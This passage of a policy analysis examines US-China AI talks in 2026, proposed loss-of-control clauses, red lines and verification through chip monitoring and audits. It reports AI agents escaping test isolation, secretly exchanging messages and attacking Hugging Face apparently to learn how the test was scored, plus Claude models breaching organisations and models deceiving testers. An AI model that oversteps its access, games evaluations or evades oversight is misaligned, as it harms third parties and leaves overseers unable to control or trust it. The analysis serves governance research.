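Sharing test methods could still be a useful start. If the two countries use different tests, neither can interpret the other's results. A government that explains its tests also gives some idea of which capabilities worry it. This information would be more convincing if the tests had led a government to delay a model, because a delay puts it at a disadvantage in a race.

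Expectations about verification have therefore shifted slightly. Before September, neither government had publicly committed to a channel for warning the other about AI incidents. Both now have, but neither has agreed to let the other check its warnings or look for incidents it chose not to report.

### How much the relationship can bear

The dialogue, the incident channel and the exchange on testing are confidence-building measures. The military understanding fits that description less well, because it is supposed to restrict what armed forces do but gives neither side new information about the other.

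Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He said the United States has an advantage in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought talking could still help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, according to VOA.

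Other American and Chinese specialists expected similarly little. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". The Chinese expert quoted in *AI Safety in China* described a "sweeping cooperation framework" as "unrealistic" and suggested narrower work on safety evaluations, terminology and exercises that simulate an AI accident.

The Shenzhen meeting is consistent with McGuire's view, because it led to an unwritten understanding but no announced breakthrough. But the limit he describes may not be fixed. In early 2026 the Trump administration had no official AI dialogue with China, and within weeks of Mythos's appearance its officials were discussing an emergency channel. A serious accident could change both governments' positions again. It could also lead them to blame each other, especially if the channel was not yet working.

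It is unclear whether the AI communication channel works, or whether the exchange promised for November took place. China's Commerce Ministry publicly announced that the two governments' new Board of Trade, which also came out of the 2026 summits, held its first meeting by video on 13 November (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government appears to have announced a comparable session on AI. They may count the leaders' own conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) said the White House's date appeared to refer to that meeting.

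Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, though the published accounts do not show whether it will include AI. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, less than a month before the trade truce expires.

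## What a declaration on loss of control would commit to, and what could be checked

Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not issued a joint statement on loss of control. Several groups have proposed what one could contain. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a Center for American Progress report from before the September summit, listed five goals: an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing the frontier (deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI), a declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The summit produced the phone line and a date for further talks, but the published texts did not mention pacing.

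Scientists have drafted stronger wording in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial ("Track II") meetings between experts from rival countries. Other researchers have written a complete draft treaty. The clauses in these documents range from acknowledging that a danger exists to setting binding limits on AI training. The weakest clauses are so easy to keep that there is little to check, while checking the strongest would require inspectors.

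### Admitting the risk and promising control

The Center for American Progress wants the presidents to affirm their concern about misalignment and loss of control. A clause recognising the risk in this way would commit them only to an opinion. A signatory would comply as long as it didn't contradict that opinion, and the other side could check by reading its speeches. Even this would be a change for Trump, who called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax" in September.

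The clause would be more useful if it described AI systems that already exist. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the July 2025 IDAIS statement from Shanghai said some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Earlier IDAIS statements had mostly described the danger as a future one. A government that signed a declaration with the Shanghai wording would find it harder to argue that regulation could wait. The signatories in Shanghai included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, but none of them could commit a government.

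Xi's statement that AI must always be under human control does not specify who has to do what. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, includes a more practical version, that mankind should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". A government could implement this by requiring every frontier developer to maintain a tested way to shut down its models. A rival government could ask to see the regulation and the test results, but could not easily confirm that the tests were realistic. The ability to shut down a model also helps only if someone notices that it needs to be stopped.

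IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which scientists agreed on in Beijing that March, turns the general principle into five prohibitions. An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It must not be able to autonomously carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm. It must not seek undue power or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. It must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

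Several of these lines forbid an ability, so a test could show that a model had crossed one before it did any harm. But the line on self-improvement may be easy to satisfy on paper. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and a company whose staff approved each step could claim to comply even if they barely understood what they were approving. The line on deception is hard to test because a model that was good enough at misleading its testers would pass.

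The scientists also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Access to global markets would depend on national rules passing an international audit. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the proposal. This is weak evidence of willingness to negotiate, since officials risk little by expressing enthusiasm at such a meeting. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has since asked governments for an international agreement on red lines that are "clear and verifiable".

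By 2026 the scientists' emphasis had moved to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a declaration about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse that mentions loss of control as one of the challenges ahead. The signatories may have judged that governments would act sooner on misuse, which American and Chinese officials were already discussing that May.

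### What counts as a "genuine security threat"

Around the start of September 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the coming talks. CCTV asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress suggested that the two governments define a genuine security threat narrowly at first, as a danger that would require both to slow down, and expand the definition later.

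Signatories would have to accept a list of capabilities or events defining loss of control, and that list would determine which complaints belonged in the talks. Washington sees some Chinese models as a security problem because attackers use them, but Beijing might attribute that complaint to competition. Beijing says American chip controls are meant to hold China back, while Washington defends them as a security measure. Each government therefore has a reason to want a definition that covers the other's conduct and excludes its own.

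They would also need to agree on what loss of control means. The Center cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that the term has many definitions in China. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the speech, Xi used a separate Chinese word for "loss of control", in his first known mention of that risk specifically from AI. Arcesati thinks he probably meant AI systems going wrong, but she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way foreign safety researchers do. The day before the speech, an essay in the Communist Party's top theory journal had suggested a wider idea of human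 control, which included preserving people's judgment and power.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes in the same collection that Xi gave AI risks unusual prominence in the speech. She attributes this to Chinese models approaching the frontier, which makes the dangers of the most capable systems more relevant to Beijing. If she is right, the two countries' concerns may become more similar as their models get closer in capability.

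American specialists tend to use the term more narrowly. When Kelly and colleagues presented their definition in China, they paired it with a method from intelligence work for spotting early signs that a system is escaping oversight. The two governments might find it easier to agree on a list of such signs than on a definition, because they would not have to agree on why AI is dangerous. Both sides could recognise, for example, that an AI agent had entered a computer system without its operator's permission.

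A definition based on events takes effect only after the event has happened. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a statement that IDAIS scientists agreed on in Venice in September 2024. The statement proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. These would take effect sooner but would depend on the quality of the capability tests.

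### Reporting incidents that others may not see

A duty to report incidents has support in both China and the U.S. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) proposes stronger communication about major incidents. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a worldwide framework for sharing information about threats, but Concordia AI points out that no government body is publicly responsible for carrying it out.

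A signatory would have to make its companies report serious incidents, then pass those reports to the other side. The other side could check compliance mainly through victims and third parties. If an American agent broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, the hospital might notice, a security firm might trace the intrusion, and Beijing could compare their findings with what Washington had told it. The lack of a warning would not prove bad faith, because Washington might not have known about the intrusion. But if Washington's warnings repeatedly arrived only after a victim had complained, Beijing would have reason to suspect that Washington was hiding other incidents.

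Incidents without an outside victim are much harder to check. If an agent copied itself to another machine inside the company that built it, foreign governments would probably not find out unless the company, an auditor or an employee revealed it. A government that voluntarily reported such an incident would give good evidence of its sincerity, because it could have kept quiet without being caught.

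The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the July attack on Hugging Face and take questions from the Chinese side. It cites Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who called the attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what loss of control could look like. A briefing would have helped Chinese officials understand what went wrong, but it would have tested American openness only to a limited extent because the attack was already public.

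According to Reuters, as cited by the Center, Washington had suggested a weaker arrangement before the talks, in which American and Chinese laboratories would "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. Neither government would have had much to check, because the duties would have fallen on companies that also wanted to protect their reputations.

### Sharing tests and safety research

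The Center proposes that both countries publish their latest work on aligning and controlling AI. Each could easily see what the other had published but not what it had held back. The Center argues that publishing would be worthwhile even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could use American methods to make their own models safer. It also claims that better control techniques do not give a long-term competitive advantage.

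That claim is doubtful, because customers and armed forces want AI agents that reliably do as they are told. A technique that keeps a model under control can also make it more useful, so companies have a commercial reason to keep some of this research secret. A narrower promise to publish evidence of dangerous behaviour and methods for detecting it might be easier to keep.

Proposals on testing go further than exchanging methods. The Venice statement that Gardels reproduces would require developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the red lines. Developers of advanced systems would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the chance of harm is low. Independent auditors would have access to a company's staff, systems and records, and a government could require experts to approve the safety case before training continued.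 China's 2025 action plan proposes shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests. According to the Center, the CCTV post mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities.

A government that receives a foreign test result needs to know that the company tested the right model and that the test measured something important. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that secure areas on chips could help confirm that the right model was tested. Only code that both sides had approved would run there, so a foreign tester could examine a model without being able to copy it. But existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a determined government. Better chips would not ensure that the test measured something important, because that depends on the science of testing AI, which is still at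 an early stage.

Audits can reveal what tests miss. An auditor who reads internal messages might learn that engineers had warned about a weakness or that managers had shortened a test to meet a deadline. But if each country audits its own companies, each has to trust the other's auditors. The Venice scientists wanted an international body that would eventually audit national rules. They also wanted independent funds for research on safety and verification, which would grow to equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

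### What pacing the frontier could mean

The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that on 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the American government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development but did not specify how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies had paused training new models after disclosing that their agents had hacked third parties, and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards.

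If a declaration promised to slow frontier AI development without saying what has to slow down, or by how much, almost any conduct would comply with it. Most treaty proposals use computing thresholds, as the EU's AI Act does. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, development above a computing threshold would be conditional on passing audits of the model and of the company's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Other proposals in their review set the first threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range that suggests little agreement about where the danger starts.

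The institutes' power to pause would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. The Trump administration has rejected "globalist" control of AI, and under this treaty a body with foreign members could stop an American company's work. Giving each national institute authority only over its own country's companies would be easier to accept, but each country would again depend on an institute it did not control.

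*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The coalition would also restrict research towards superintelligence. Outside monitored data centres, nobody could assemble more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

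If one H100 performs roughly 10^15 useful operations per second, sixteen would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster would at first pose little threat. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would need just over a day. Inspectors who came once a year could easily miss a banned run there, which is why the proposal relies on continuous monitoring.

The cap is lower than the computing already used for some widely available models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on the same scale. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up benefits and the American lead in AI, and that verification could leak secrets. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these drawbacks, and that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. Governments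 that think the danger is much smaller would be unlikely to agree. But the proposal would also reduce misuse and mass unemployment, so two governments could support a halt because of different fears.

### Watching chips and data centres

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could count missiles and watch their destruction. AI inspectors would have a harder task because the same chip can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

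Anyone checking compliance would first have to find the chips. Companies would declare the chips they owned, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use and informants. New chips would be easier to track because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Servers around the world might also locate future chips by timing their responses, since the delay limits how far away a chip can be, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

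Inspectors would then need to find out what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers that both sides trusted. If the recorded jobs accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would remain for a secret training run. Another method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions send out mostly text. A group of 128 chips could therefore have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside.

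Most of these technical methods need years of development, but physical access can often take their place, so governments that wanted an agreement quickly could begin by letting inspectors into data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a last resort, in which a country would switch off its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they had no power. This would be convincing but would also end all permitted uses of the chips. Interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers need no new technology and could help check almost any clause.

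### What the monitors would miss

Even good chip monitoring would reveal little about a model that a company uses only internally. Inspectors might be able to tell that the chips were running a model rather than training one, but not what the model could do or what the company was using it for. A model that automated AI research could speed up the development of its successors without any prohibited training run.

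A dangerous model would also be difficult to contain after training. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary external drive. A government could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still have no way to prove it had done so. This is a strong reason to set limits on training before such a model exists.

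Algorithmic progress would weaken those limits over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The hidden cluster of 16 chips needed two years to train a model with 10^24 operations. After two years of progress, it could train an equally capable model in about 80 days at the slower rate, or in less than five hours at the faster rate. Memory and other constraints could make the real times longer, but the governments would still have to keep lowering the cap.

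Inspectors cannot count algorithmic improvements the way they count chips, so the draft treaty also restricts research. Governments would interview researchers about their work and look for signs of a secret programme. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, and others might notice if many of them stopped working publicly. This check would be much less useful if AI systems did the research.

Military sites would also be hard to check, because a government might refuse to let a rival inspect a classified data centre even if it contained nothing prohibited. A country could also divide a large training run among many small clusters, each below the monitoring threshold. This is difficult with current techniques, but Barnett expects that improvements could force inspectors to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

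### A promise to negotiate a treaty

A promise to negotiate would require less immediate change than a commitment to pacing. Each government would have to appoint negotiators, meet by an agreed date and propose text. The other side could check all of this without inspectors if the statement named a date and a subject.

The negotiations could aim for less than a complete halt. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (GCSP, 2026), Thomas Greminger, head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, in which countries would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. The Strategic Foresight Group, which proposed the compact, sees it as a light framework rather than heavy regulation. Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to their much stricter treaty.

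Negotiators would also have to decide how any limits would end. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty. For AI, he recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This should give the remaining countries time to respond before a competitor gets too far ahead. A clause on ending the limits might make both governments more willing to start talks, because neither would have to accept a permanent restriction on a technology whose benefits are still uncertain.

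### The Hugging Face attack under each clause

METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and attacked Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but METR found that they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

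Had the United States and China already agreed to the possible clauses, the attack would have affected them differently.

| Clause | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|
| **Recognising the risk** | Irrelevant to compliance |
| **Keeping AI under human control** | Arguably breached |
| **Defining a genuine security threat** | Triggered if the definition covers unauthorised access |
| **Notifying incidents** | Triggered if the incident met the threshold |
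| **Sharing tests and safety research** | Triggered if the clause covers failures during testing |
| **Pacing the frontier** | Not a breach of a training cap, but a possible reason for auditors to order a pause |
| **Negotiating a treaty** | Irrelevant to compliance |

The two governments could easily disagree about whether the attack broke the human control clause. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were probably responsible, so it was not effectively overseeing them for that week. But it could still contain them once it found out, so the attack would not meet a definition under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The governments might also dispute who had broken the promise. The agents were a company's, so the US government would be at fault only if it had promised to make companies prevent loss of control.

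Notification would have depended on the victim as well as the developer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. Beijing could therefore have learned about the attack from public reports before Washington knew who was behind it. In August, OpenAI and METR published reports containing much of the information that a clause on sharing test failures would have required.

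Other incidents might stay hidden for longer. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A rule requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would not help until someone discovered the breach.

Chip monitoring would probably not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were using models OpenAI had already trained. An inspector checking only for large training runs would have seen this as permitted use. Audits under the conditional treaty might have found weaknesses in how OpenAI isolated its agents, and auditors could have ordered a pause afterwards. A low enough training cap could have prevented the attack, but only if governments had adopted it before OpenAI trained the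 models.

### Who would have to act first

In its post, CCTV demanded that the United States first prove its rules were equally effective against American companies. It named Anthropic and asked why Washington should expect China to restrict Chinese models before the United States had investigated American companies and subjected them to outside audits. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong notes that leading American AI companies have themselves warned of the risks and pressed for tighter rules. Beijing may therefore find it odd for the US government to begin with China's models.

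The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has already done most of what the post demanded. The federal government used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, while exempting Chinese open models from its voluntary framework. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) later confirmed a federal inquiry.

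These steps only partly meet the Chinese demand. The framework was still secret in September, so Beijing could not know what it required of American companies, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. Publishing the framework would be a relatively easy way for Washington to show that its rules bind its own companies.

Each government can also argue that the other would not slow down. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The CCTV post makes the Chinese argument less directly, implying that China should not accept limits while American companies escape them. Both arguments are strong against a promise that nobody can check but weaker against monitored limits, because either government could resume development if it caught the other cheating.

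Bessent's claim is also a prediction about Beijing, and American officials could test it, as the Center recommends, by asking whether China would accept a particular limit. The Center suspects that the Communist Party fears a runaway American model more than a Chinese one, because the resulting chaos could threaten the party's rule. That is an American interpretation of Chinese motives, so an answer from China would be more useful.

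The length of a pause matters too. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a unilateral American pause. Bessent therefore has a good case against pausing alone for a year, but a delay of a few weeks to fix a safety problem would use up only part of the lead.

Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua contributors, recommends that the two countries first cooperate in areas less sensitive than nuclear weapons, because mutual transparency about those weapons is hard to achieve. This may be the only politically realistic approach, but it would delay limits on AI, and Barnett warns that the spread of chips and better algorithms could make such limits progressively harder to verify. He considers some of these changes almost impossible to reverse. Governments that do not want a limit yet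 could track new chips and declare their large data centres now, so that they would be able to verify a limit later.
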